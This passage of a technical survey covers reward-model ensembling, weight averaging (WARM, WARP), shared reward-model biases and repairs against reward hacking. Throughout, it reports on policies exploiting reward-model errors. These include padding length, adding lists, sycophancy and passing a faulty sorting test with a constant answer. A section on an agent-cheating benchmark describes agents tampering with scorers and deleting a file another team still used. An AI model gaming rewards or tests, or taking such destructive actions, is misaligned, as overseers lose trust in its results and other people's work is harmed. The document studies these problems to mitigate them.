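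These value models had learned different goals, so their weights were probably harder to average than those of WARM's reward models, which makes the small losses reassuring. The comparison shows that one averaged network can closely approximate an ensemble. But because Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume with the same reward models that had supplied the training signal, it doesn't show that the averaged network is any harder to exploit.

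### Accuracy or cost?

The table compares the methods for M reward models of equal size. Running costs are relative to a single reward model.

| Method | Training | Memory when scoring | Computation when scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | M runs | M networks | About M times | Conservative rules resisted hacking better than the mean |
| Shared network with several heads | One run | One network and small heads | About the same | Gold reward similar to three full models |
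| LoRA ensemble | M runs with few trained weights | One network and M sets of corrections | About M times | Better than separate heads in one comparison |
| Weight average | M runs | One network | The same | Level with or ahead of the mean rule, mixed against conservative rules |
| UMM-RM | One run, about twice as long | One network | The same | Higher gold reward than ensembles and WARM on one small model |

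Fu and Xue's measurements closely match the expected running times. Their four-model ensemble took 4.04 times as long to score a batch as a single reward model, while the merged UMM-RM took the same time as the single model.

On this evidence, the main advantage of weight averaging is that it takes less compute than an ensemble, because only one network has to run. It does about as well as averaging the scores of several reward models, and sometimes better. Outside the original WARM experiments, there is little evidence that it resists reward hacking better than an ensemble that combines scores conservatively.

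The saving matters more when the reward models are large relative to the policy. As a rough guide, running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Writing a response, checking it against the SFT model for the KL penalty and training on it therefore take about as much compute as running the policy five times. With the sizes used for WARM, an eight-billion-parameter policy and one-billion-parameter reward models, replacing one reward model with three adds only about 5% to the total, and replacing it with ten adds about 22%. If the reward models are as large as the policy, using three instead of one adds a third to the total, and using ten multiplies it by 2.5.

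A developer with small reward models can therefore run a modest ensemble and use the worst-case rule. Weight averaging makes more sense when the reward model is large or memory is limited. Even then, a shared network with several heads is an alternative that needs only one training run and still gives some measure of disagreement. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their design with WARM, so it is unclear whether averaging several fully trained networks into one resists hacking better than using several heads on the same features.

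## Which reward model errors survive averaging?

No method of combining reward models removes an error that all of them make. If every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, their average does too.

### A floor that more models cannot lower

Suppose that a reward model's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true reward, has two parts:

errorᵢ = s + uᵢ

Every model makes the shared error s, while uᵢ belongs to model i alone and is independent of the rest. Let σ² be the variance of each model's error across responses, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The shared part then has variance ρσ², and the individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the scores of M models leaves s as it was but makes the individual parts partly cancel, so the variance of the average's error is

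ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

These are the variance and covariance terms of the DiWA formula in another notation. So with ρ = 0.5, the total is again 0.58σ² for six models, and it never drops below 0.5σ² however many models are averaged.

Training pushes a policy to raise the averaged score, whatever the score consists of. Suppose that the true reward also has variance σ², and that the true reward and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Choosing responses with higher scores then raises each component in proportion to its variance. For ρ = 0.5, each extra point of averaged reward consists on average of:

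| Models averaged | True reward | Shared error | Individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Averaging helps because more of each point of reward is real improvement. But the shared error grows too, and with six models it accounts for about 86% of the error the policy picks up.

This calculation covers selection from a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning can exploit errors much further, because the policy can write responses unlike any in that set and will keep changing in the same direction as long as the score rises. If every reward model adds a hundredth of a point per extra word, so does their average, and a response with 300 extra words gains three points however many models the developer averages. An error specific to one model adds much less to the average, because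 the other models' scores dilute it.

The formula is only approximate for a weight average, which can further shrink errors that only some runs have learned. But a cue that every run learns equally strongly also survives weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM will probably do so too. The correlation ρ is also likely to be high among the reward models that WARM averages, which share their pre-training, preference data and initial scoring layer.

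### Five pre-trainings and five fine-tunings

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the overlap between reward models comes from pre-training. They pre-trained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times for each task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were TL;DR summarization, helpful chatbot answers, and summaries that had to be factually consistent with their source.

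The 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training each selected the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pre-training made more similar errors. One model's top-scoring response also scored much higher under models fine-tuned from the same network than under models with different pre-training.

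The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. With the largest reward models on TL;DR, they chose summaries by best-of-N sampling and used an even larger T5 reward model to judge how often these beat summaries from the SFT model.

| Reward model | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pre-training seeds | 90% |

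Reinforcement learning gave a similar ranking. The score from the larger T5 judge often fell during training against a single reward model, and in many cases against ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members differed in pre-training, the score fell only with reward models of the smallest size. Scores from a second judge, a PaLM-2 model not trained on the preference data, showed more hacking than the T5 judge's scores. The T5 judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

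Some hacks persisted even with varied pre-training. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in roughly half the answers when the policy was trained against the ensemble or against any of three of the five individual models. On TL;DR, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest character sequence that a summary shared with the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

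The lists are the most surprising case, because the labels did not favor them overall. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Earlier research had found that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can be too confident about very unfamiliar ones. A policy can learn to produce outputs on which every reward model makes the same extrapolation error. The models then agree, so penalizing disagreement does not correct the error. In these experiments the choice of rule made little difference anyway, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any other.

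### The diversity that weight averaging gives up

Ensembles with different pre-training helped the most. In the TL;DR test, they gained 4.7 points over a single model, while ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds gained 2.0. WARM is closer to the ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, because the weights of separately pre-trained networks generally can't be averaged.

A made-up example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a reward model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is common to all reward models, 0.2 is common to those with the same pre-training and 0.5 is particular to each. Averaging five models from one pre-trained network leaves

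0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5/5 = 0.60

and adding more such models can't bring the total below 0.5. Five models from five separately pre-trained networks leave

0.3 + 0.2/5 + 0.5/5 = 0.44

and the floor drops to 0.3.

A developer could combine the two approaches by averaging weights within each pre-trained family, then averaging the scores of the resulting networks. With five families of five models, the error would fall to about 0.36, and the developer would run five networks instead of 25. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pre-trained T5 networks, so researchers could test this at small scale with little compute.

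For large models, the cost of repeated pre-training is a serious obstacle. Starting from different companies' existing models avoids this cost, but those models may have learned from much of the same web text and preference data. No mixture removes the 0.3 that all the models share.

### Biases in strong reward models

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still share errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

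| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make correct answers to school mathematics problems nearly three times as long | The older model favored long answers, and several recent ones penalized them |
| Overconfidence | Add an expression of doubt to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | The models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time |
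| Writing style | Correlate rewards with how typical a response is of one particular language model | Correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. The models have different base networks and come from three developers, so even a mixed ensemble would probably keep this error.

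Length is different because older and newer models err in opposite directions. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias against long answers to training data that developers had curated to remove the earlier bias toward them. An ensemble that mixed old and new models might cancel some of this bias. The models that WARM averages are all trained on one preference dataset, so they would probably share the same length bias.

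Other errors vary widely between reward models. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs, each with one good and one flawed response. For the legal and policy questions, they had a language model add a single flaw to the good response while keeping its length and structure. Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of all test pairs. The gap was wider on one type of flaw involving fake or unsupported authority, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters was right 34% of the time and another with 1.8 billion was right 94% of the time. An ensemble could benefit from such differences, but a weight average can't combine these models.

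Removing appropriate caveats caused errors more consistently in the eight reward models. The best model scored the response with caveats higher only 77% of the time, and another did so 21% of the time. This fits the bias toward confident answers that Fein and colleagues found in a largely different set of models.

### Suppressing one bias can feed another

Once developers know about a shared bias, they can penalize it directly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the reward models from the earlier study and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They used four random seeds for each setting.

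The penalty shortened the responses from 204 tokens on average to 170. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. This is probably because hedges take up words and reward models already score hedged responses lower, so a length penalty adds to the policy's incentive to leave hedges out.

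Averaging doesn't single out one feature in this way, and the experiment doesn't show that it has the same side effect. But averaging also reduces only some errors. As the errors specific to individual models shrink, a larger fraction of what the policy gains from errors comes from those the models share.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot use any score computed on a fixed set of test responses to reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, and only the policy from which training starts changes. The test scores are then identical, but the outcomes range from real improvement to harm. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward, then measure both its true quality and its other habits, including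 length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found too little reported about any of them to rule out substitution.

By this standard, WARM's reinforcement learning runs are much better evidence than its accuracy on shifted comparisons. But a control reward is a single number, so a policy can increase it while developing a new undesirable behavior.

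### Repairs for shared errors

Some repairs work on the scoring layer. This layer takes the network's final list of features, h, and computes the score w·h, where w is a list of weights. Liu and colleagues collect pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed response, average the differences between the two responses' features, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v that represents one type of flaw. They then edit the scoring weights:

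w_new = w − α(v·w)v

With α = 1, moving a response's features along v no longer changes its score. The researchers remove several directions at once and use α values between 1.1 and 2.5, which turn the old preference into a penalty.

For example, suppose a reward model has two features, quality and polish, with weights of 3 and 2. A response with quality 2 and polish 1 scores 8, and a worse but more polished one with quality 1 and polish 4 scores 11. Removing the polish direction changes the weights to 3 and 0, so the scores become 6 and 3 and the better response scores higher.

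Across the eight reward models, this edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points and raised the average score on a separate benchmark by 2.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not train policies against the edited models, so substitution remains possible.

Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the features instead of the scoring weights. For a single direction with α = 1, the two edits are equivalent, since both give the score w·h − (v·w)(v·h). The methods differ in how they find the direction. Fein and colleagues compare, for instance, long and short versions of correct answers. Their edit reduced the length and overconfidence biases with little loss of accuracy. It failed on sycophancy because it couldn't make the reward models less willing to agree with users who were wrong without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were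 right.

Causal decomposition changes the training of the reward model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, treat each response as a combination of the prompt's intent and artifacts unrelated to the prompt, such as padding or a flattering tone. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. The decoder sees four responses to each prompt from different sources, so it learns to rely on what they have in common. Its reconstruction error, e, is low when a response fits the prompt. The reward model then trains on a modified loss:

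loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k(e⁺ − e⁻) )

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the errors for the preferred and rejected responses, and k sets the strength of the correction. In theory, the result is the ordinary reward minus k times the reconstruction error, so a response loses reward for straying from the prompt. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

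The decoder measures relevance rather than quality. It picked an original answer over a rewrite with added stylistic artifacts 87.7% of the time but did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. It can also treat a refusal of a harmful request as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the correction when the preferred response has a much higher reconstruction error than the rejected one. Agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion is a harder case, because the method relies on the assumption that artifacts don't depend on the prompt, and the suggestion is part of the prompt.

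Both kinds of repair could in principle be combined with weight averaging. A WARM model has one ordinary scoring layer, so a developer could edit that layer after averaging, using directions measured in the averaged network. The developer could also add the decoder's correction to the loss of every reward model before averaging, since it changes neither the architecture nor the starting weights. Averaging would then reduce the errors specific to individual models, while the repair addressed a known error they share. But these repairs come from work on single reward models, so it is unclear whether the benefits add up. Ramé and colleagues similarly suggest retraining the last layer or penalizing cues that work only in some settings.

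### When the reward is a test

In coding and agent tasks, the reward often comes from a program that checks the result rather than from a learned model. Suppose the only test of a sorting function checks whether it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A policy can earn full reward with a function that always returns [1, 2, 3]. Running the same test ten times and averaging the results changes nothing, because ρ equals 1 in the formula above and the variance stays at σ² for any M. If the reward also includes a score from a learned model, averaging can improve that score, but the faulty test will still accept the wrong function. The developer has to fix the test or add others that fail in different ways.

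Current agents still cheat, at widely varying rates. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

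Cheating in this benchmark includes tampering with the scorer and other violations. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates therefore cover more than the exploitation of faulty tests, and they don't show whether the agents learned to cheat from faulty tests during training.

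## How does averaging policies limit drift from the starting model?

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages policies and leaves the reward model unchanged. It aims to improve the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the starting model. A low KL limits reward hacking and helps a policy retain its abilities from pre-training and give varied answers to the same prompt.

They developed the method on Gemma "7B", an open Google model that is weak by the standards of 2026. Their reward model was the largest they had, so they had no stronger model to supply a control reward, and the rewards in their fronts are proxy rewards.

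### One round of WARP

WARP runs in rounds. Each round begins from a set of weights θ_init, which in the first round are those of the SFT model.

1. Make M copies of θ_init and train each with reinforcement learning for T steps. The KL penalty compares each policy with a moving average of its own weights, the EMA anchor.
2. Merge the M trained policies into one, θ_slerp, by spherical interpolation (SLERP).
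3. Move the merged policy part of the way back to the start of the round (LITI): θ_η = (1 − η)θ_init + ηθ_slerp.
4. Use θ_η as θ_init in the next round.

The main experiments used M = 2, β = 0.1 and η = 0.3, with 9,000 training steps in the first round. The copies receive the same prompts in different orders, which Ramé and colleagues found to be enough variation for merging to help. After the last round, the developer can interpolate between the SFT model and the final merged policy, varying η from 0 to 1 to get different balances of reward and KL without further training.

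Only one of these steps brings the policy closer to where it started.

| Step | What it averages | Effect on distance from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| EMA anchor | One policy's weights over time | Slows drift without setting a limit |
| SLERP | M trained policies | Keeps about the distance of a single run |
| LITI | The merged policy and the start of the round | Shortens the distance |
| Next round | Nothing | Adds new drift to what remains |

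### A penalty that follows the policy

In the KL penalty, WARP replaces the SFT model with the EMA anchor, which it updates after every training step:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ)θ_ema + μθ

The policy then maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ema(y|x) ]

With μ = 0.01, the anchor keeps 99% of its old value at each step. The influence of any earlier set of weights shrinks as 0.99ⁿ, so it halves about every 69 steps. After 690 steps the SFT weights make up less than a thousandth of the anchor, and a run lasts 9,000. (The description of one experiment gives μ = 0.1, which would cut the half-life to under seven steps. Ramé and colleagues state elsewhere that all their EMA runs used 0.01.)

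If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the anchor trails it by about 100 steps. The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy has moved recently, which limits how fast it drifts. A penalty against a fixed reference would instead limit how far the policy moves from the starting model in total.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, worked out this motion for plain gradient steps, assuming that the gradient of the reward and the curvature of the KL change slowly. In any one direction, the gap between the policy and its anchor settles at

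gap = αg / (μ + αβF)

Here α is the learning rate, g is the slope of the reward in that direction, and F measures how sharply the KL rises. The anchor moves by μ times the gap at each step. Once the gap is constant, the policy must be moving at the same speed:

speed = μ × gap = αg / (1 + αβF/μ)

With a fixed reference (μ = 0), the policy slows to a stop where the penalty balances the reward. With any positive μ, the policy keeps moving as long as moving increases its reward. If μ and αβF are both 0.01, the penalty halves the policy's speed. If αβF rises to 0.09 and μ stays the same, the penalty cuts the speed to a tenth. The penalty slows the policy most in the directions that change its outputs most.

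The formula also implies that halving μ affects speed the same way as doubling β, because only the ratio β/μ matters. Ramé and colleagues found roughly this when they tried μ = 0.005 and β = 0.2. Both changes slowed training and slightly improved the KL-reward front. The match can only be rough because WARP uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step. Too strong a penalty makes training unstable. If αβF exceeds 2 − μ in some direction, the policy overshoots its anchor by more each time.

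The penalty never stops the drift, so Ramé and colleagues ended any run whose KL from the SFT model reached 200.

### Is a moving reference just a weaker penalty?

The EMA anchor allows more drift than a fixed SFT reference, yet it gave a better front in the WARP experiments. Ramé and colleagues offer two explanations. The penalty loosens gradually, so the policy changes little at first and can change more freely later. The anchor may also be a better model than the current policy, because averaging weights over time often improves a network. The penalty would then pull the policy towards an improved version of itself. In support of the second explanation, they found that the moving average of a policy's weights matched or beat the policy on the front.

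Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a simpler moving reference. They trained against a fixed reference for a while, reset it to the current policy, and repeated. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy's probabilities by e^(r/β), apart from a normalizing constant. After i stages the policy is

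π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × e^(i × r(x, y)/β)

This is also the optimum for a single stage with the weaker penalty β/i, so in theory five stages at β = 0.3 lead to the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06.

In practice, one-billion-parameter Pythia policies trained on TL;DR summarization with and without reference resets reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The policy trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% for a fixed reference with a tuned penalty. Lowering β in stages while keeping the SFT reference also helped, but not as much. Resets gave no advantage for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, which had win rates of 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

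Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to long training between resets. Once the reward levels off, the policy settles into flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. They reset the reference every 200 steps, and longer gaps generally worked better. Their results show that a moving reference can do more than weaken the penalty. However, their explanation may not apply to WARP, because its anchor moves at every step and the policy never trains for long against a fixed reference.

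WARP subtracts the log ratio for the whole response from the reward, so the update for each token also reflects how far all the later tokens diverge from the anchor, which matters for long responses. Zhang and Ba trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and compared WARP with GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models that penalizes each token only for its own divergence. WARP averaged 10.6% accuracy and GRPO 31.2%. Adding an EMA anchor to GRPO raised its accuracy to 34.8%, so the moving anchor probably didn't cause WARP's lower accuracy.

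### Two midpoints between policies

The second stage merges the trained policies through their task vectors. For two policies these are δ₁ = θ₁ − θ_init and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ_init, with an angle Ω between them. Linear interpolation, or LERP, gives

θ_init + (1 − λ)δ₁ + λδ₂

and spherical interpolation, or SLERP, gives

θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] δ₂

WARP uses λ = ½ for two policies and applies SLERP separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers, because the angle can differ between layers.

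Suppose that the task vectors have equal length l and are at right angles, which is close to what Ramé and colleagues measured. LERP takes half of each vector, so the length of the merged task vector is

l × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71l

SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 45°/sin 90°, or 0.71, and the length is

l × √(0.71² + 0.71²) = l

More generally, the LERP midpoint has length l × cos(Ω/2), while SLERP always preserves l. At Ω = 60°, the LERP midpoint would keep 87% of the length.

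The difference in length explains most of the difference in behavior. Suppose each policy gained G points of reward at a KL of K. For small changes, the reward gained from each task vector is proportional to how much of it the merge uses, and KL is roughly proportional to the square of the merged vector's length. LERP then gains ½G + ½G = G, the same reward as a single run, at a KL of 0.71² × K, or about half of K. SLERP gains 0.71G + 0.71G, or about 1.41G, at the same KL as a single run.

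The experiments followed this pattern. LERP mainly lowered KL, while SLERP raised reward and slightly increased KL. Ramé and colleagues also prove a weaker result, that LERP's KL is no higher than the average KL of the two policies. They assume a linear regime, in which a network's predictions change in proportion to changes in its weights.

The SLERP midpoint lies on the same line from the starting point as the LERP midpoint, but 1.41 times as far out. If every layer had exactly this geometry, a developer could reach the SLERP midpoint by stretching the LERP one, and both methods would trace the same KL-reward front. When Ramé and colleagues tried stretching, the two fronts were similar at low KL, but SLERP did better at high KL. This may be because some layers have other angles, since SLERP stretches each layer by a different amount.

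SLERP does have a practical advantage when M is larger. With a fixed η, it keeps the step the same size as the developer adds policies, whereas LERP shrinks it. For example, the LERP average of five task vectors at right angles has only 0.45 of their length.

For more than two policies, WARP merges the first two, then adds the others one at a time, giving the Mth policy λ = 1/M. This weights them unequally. With five task vectors at right angles, the first two get a coefficient of 0.54 each and the last gets only 0.31. Ramé and colleagues call this extension suboptimal and note that the order affects the result, though their results varied little. By the calculation above, if each policy gained G, the uneven weights would give 2.19G, compared with 2.24G for equal weights with the same total length. This small difference may explain why their results varied little.

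### Why the task vectors are nearly at right angles

The full weights of the trained policies point in almost the same direction, because training changes them very little. SLERP on the full weights is therefore nearly the same as LERP, and Ramé and colleagues confirmed that the two perform similarly. The task vectors leave out the shared starting weights, and the angles between them are close to 90°. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning found angles between 40° and 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning produces wider angles because each policy trains on its own responses, while supervised runs all imitate the same answers.

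*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. It analyzes algorithms such as GRPO, which score each response relative to the others for the same prompt, so the weights on the responses add up to zero. If every response pushes the network partly in the same direction, that shared part cancels. Supervised fine-tuning has no negative weights, so the shared part remains in every update. However, the argument is about gradients from different tasks. WARP's policies all learn the same task, and a direction that separates good responses from bad ones would not cancel.

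Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions would also be expected to be about 90° apart, so an angle of 90° doesn't show that the policies learned different useful things, or that they learned nothing in common. If two task vectors share a component that is 28% of each vector's length and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.28², or 0.08, and the angle is about 85°. Averaging preserves the shared component while the unrelated parts partly cancel. SLERP then stretches the result, so the shared component grows to about 38% of the merged vector's length.

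McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found a small overlap of this kind. McClendon trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, using easier tasks for one and harder tasks for the other. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.06 to 0.10, which is well above the value for random changes of the same form but well below the value for two checkpoints of one run. It grew during training. McClendon cautions that even when the overall cosine is small, the overlap can be large in the few directions that matter most.

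Merging also requires that one policy's changes don't damage what another has learned. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) tested this by moving the weights of a model trained on one task in the direction learned from another task. Performance on the original task stayed stable for models trained by reinforcement learning and fell noticeably for those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Random weight changes had little effect on either kind of model.

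### Moving part of the way back

LITI applies the idea behind WiSE-FT to policies. WiSE-FT averages an image model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the final layer of the image model CLIP raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the whole network and then applied WiSE-FT, which raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and also improved ImageNet accuracy. They recommend the midpoint between the two sets of weights as a default. WARP stays closer to the starting model, with η = 0.3, to lower KL.

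Moving back toward the starting model lowers reward as well as KL, so LITI is useful only if KL falls faster, as it does near the starting model. KL is zero at the start and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and it grows roughly as η². Reward normally has a nonzero slope at the start, so it grows roughly as η. At η = 0.3, the policy keeps about 30% of the reward gain with about 9% (0.3²) of the KL. At η = 0.5, it keeps about half the gain with a quarter of the KL.

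This alone doesn't show that LITI beats stopping training early. If a policy moved in a straight line during training, LITI would only recover its earlier checkpoints. But training also includes random movement, caused by the particular responses the policy happens to sample. Suppose that half of the final KL comes from steady movement and half from random steps. The squared distance covered by random steps grows in proportion to their number, so after 30% of training the KL would be

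0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.195

or 19.5% of its final value, for 30% of the reward gain. LITI offers the same gain for 9%, because it shrinks the random movement along with everything else. Merging separate runs first should cancel more of that randomness. This fits the finding of Ramé and colleagues that LITI improved the front much less when they applied it to a single policy. Averaging four late checkpoints from that policy's run before applying LITI didn't help.

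### How far the approximation holds

The figures of 30% and 9% come from a local approximation, and a policy trained for 9,000 steps may be too far from its starting point for them to apply. In their experiments, Ramé and colleagues found that KL was convex in η but "almost linear", while the reward rose quickly at first and then flattened. At η = 0.3, these policies therefore probably kept closer to 30% of the KL than 9%, but they also kept more than 30% of the reward gain. Much of LITI's benefit at that point came from the early rise in reward, which the approximation leaves out.

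The lemmas in the paper's appendix give a weaker result that is meant to hold at any distance. Under the linear regime, Ramé and colleagues treat the LITI policy as a mixture that takes a share η of its probabilities from the trained policy and the rest from the SFT model. Because KL is convex, the mixture has at most η times the trained policy's KL. They then assume, based on their measurements, that it keeps at least a share η of the reward gain. The LITI front then lies on or above the straight line between the two policies. At η = 0.3, for example, the LITI policy would keep at least 30% of the gain with at most 30% of the KL.

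The step from linear predictions to mixed probabilities is questionable. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities through an exponential, so if the raw scores change linearly with the weights, LITI gives a geometric mixture instead:

π_η ∝ π_SFT^(1 − η) × π_trained^η

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability one half under the SFT model. Training raises the log-odds of the better response from 0 to 10, making it almost certain. At η = 0.3, the LITI policy gives that response log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. Its KL is 0.50, which is 73% of the trained policy's 0.69 and far above both the lemma's limit of 30% and the local estimate of 9%. But it also keeps 91% of the reward gain, so the trade-off between reward and KL is still better than the straight line.

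*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that if a policy is the exact optimum for a KL penalty β, mixing it geometrically with the SFT model, with weight η on the policy, gives the exact optimum for the penalty β/η. No other policy has a higher average reward at the same KL. For β = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the mixture would match the optimal policy for a penalty of 0.33. WARP meets these conditions only loosely, because its anchor moves, its training stops before any optimum, and interpolating weights only approximates mixing probabilities. Even an exact match would be optimal only for the proxy reward, including its errors.

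### Starting the next round further out

The next round starts from the LITI policy and also resets the EMA anchor to it. From then on, nothing in the training objective refers to the SFT model.

This lets drift build up. If each round's merged task vector has length l, the second round starts 0.3l from the SFT model. Before LITI, the second round's merged policy is 1.3l away if it continues in the same direction, or about 1.04l away if it moves at right angles. After five rounds in the same direction, the LITI policy would be 1.5l away, further than the first round's merged policy. If all five rounds moved at right angles to one another, it would be 0.67l away. Ramé and colleagues found that both reward and KL increased from round to round.

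They compare η to a learning rate for the whole procedure. In their tests, η = 0.5 gave better results at high KL, while η = 0.3 was better below a KL of about 65. A small η suits a developer who can run more rounds, and a larger one gets further with limited compute. They also tried moving back towards the SFT model in later rounds instead of towards the start of the round, which gave similar fronts. They kept the start of the round as the target because it allowed steady progress towards higher KL at a constant η.

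Separate evidence suggests that interpolated weights make a good starting point for reinforcement learning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) interpolated between early and late checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Early checkpoints gave more varied answers, and late ones were more accurate on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning from the interpolated model reached higher accuracy with less data than training from either kind of checkpoint.

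To keep KL below a fixed limit, a developer can measure KL from the SFT model at several values of η and choose the largest that stays within the limit. None of these formulas can supply that value, because η sets a share of the distance in weight space and the KL at that point depends on the training run.

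## Did averaged policies hack their reward less?

The WARP experiments can't directly show whether averaged policies hacked their reward less, because no stronger reward model was left to provide a control reward. On Hugging Face, Ramé introduced WARP as a way to optimize reward "while mitigating forgetting/hacking". The evidence that it mitigates hacking is indirect: proxy reward at a given KL, comparisons with other models' answers, and benchmark scores.

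### Reward and KL on Gemma "7B"

In their first experiment, from 2024, Ramé and colleagues compared reference models for the KL penalty. Each run stopped after 9,000 steps or when its KL from the SFT model reached 200.

| Reference model | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 (no penalty) | Reward rose very fast, and KL reached 200 in about 1,000 steps |
| SFT model | 0.01 | Matched the EMA anchor at low KL, then leveled off at a reward of about −0.46 |
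| SFT model | 0.1 | Leveled off early, at a reward of about −0.62 |
| EMA anchor | 0.1 | Best KL-reward front |

Only the differences between these rewards matter. The EMA anchor's advantage over a well-chosen fixed penalty is less certain than its advantage over a badly chosen one, because the paper discusses no penalty strength between 0 and 0.01. A fixed penalty in that range might have let the reward rise past −0.46 without KL growing uncontrollably.

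Merging improved the front further. When the researchers merged two policies and moved the result back towards the SFT model, it earned more reward at a given KL than either policy had during training. A developer could get any policy on a training curve by stopping early, so WARP beat early stopping on proxy reward. Training the policies for longer before merging them helped at both high and low KL. To reach low KL, the developer moves the merged policy further back towards the SFT model.

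The front rose as the number of merged policies increased to five, the largest number tested. It also rose in each of five successive rounds of merging two policies, though by less after the first few. Merging five policies in one round takes 45,000 training steps and merging two in each of three rounds takes 46,000, but the paper doesn't discuss which is the better use of compute.

### Preference scores and benchmarks

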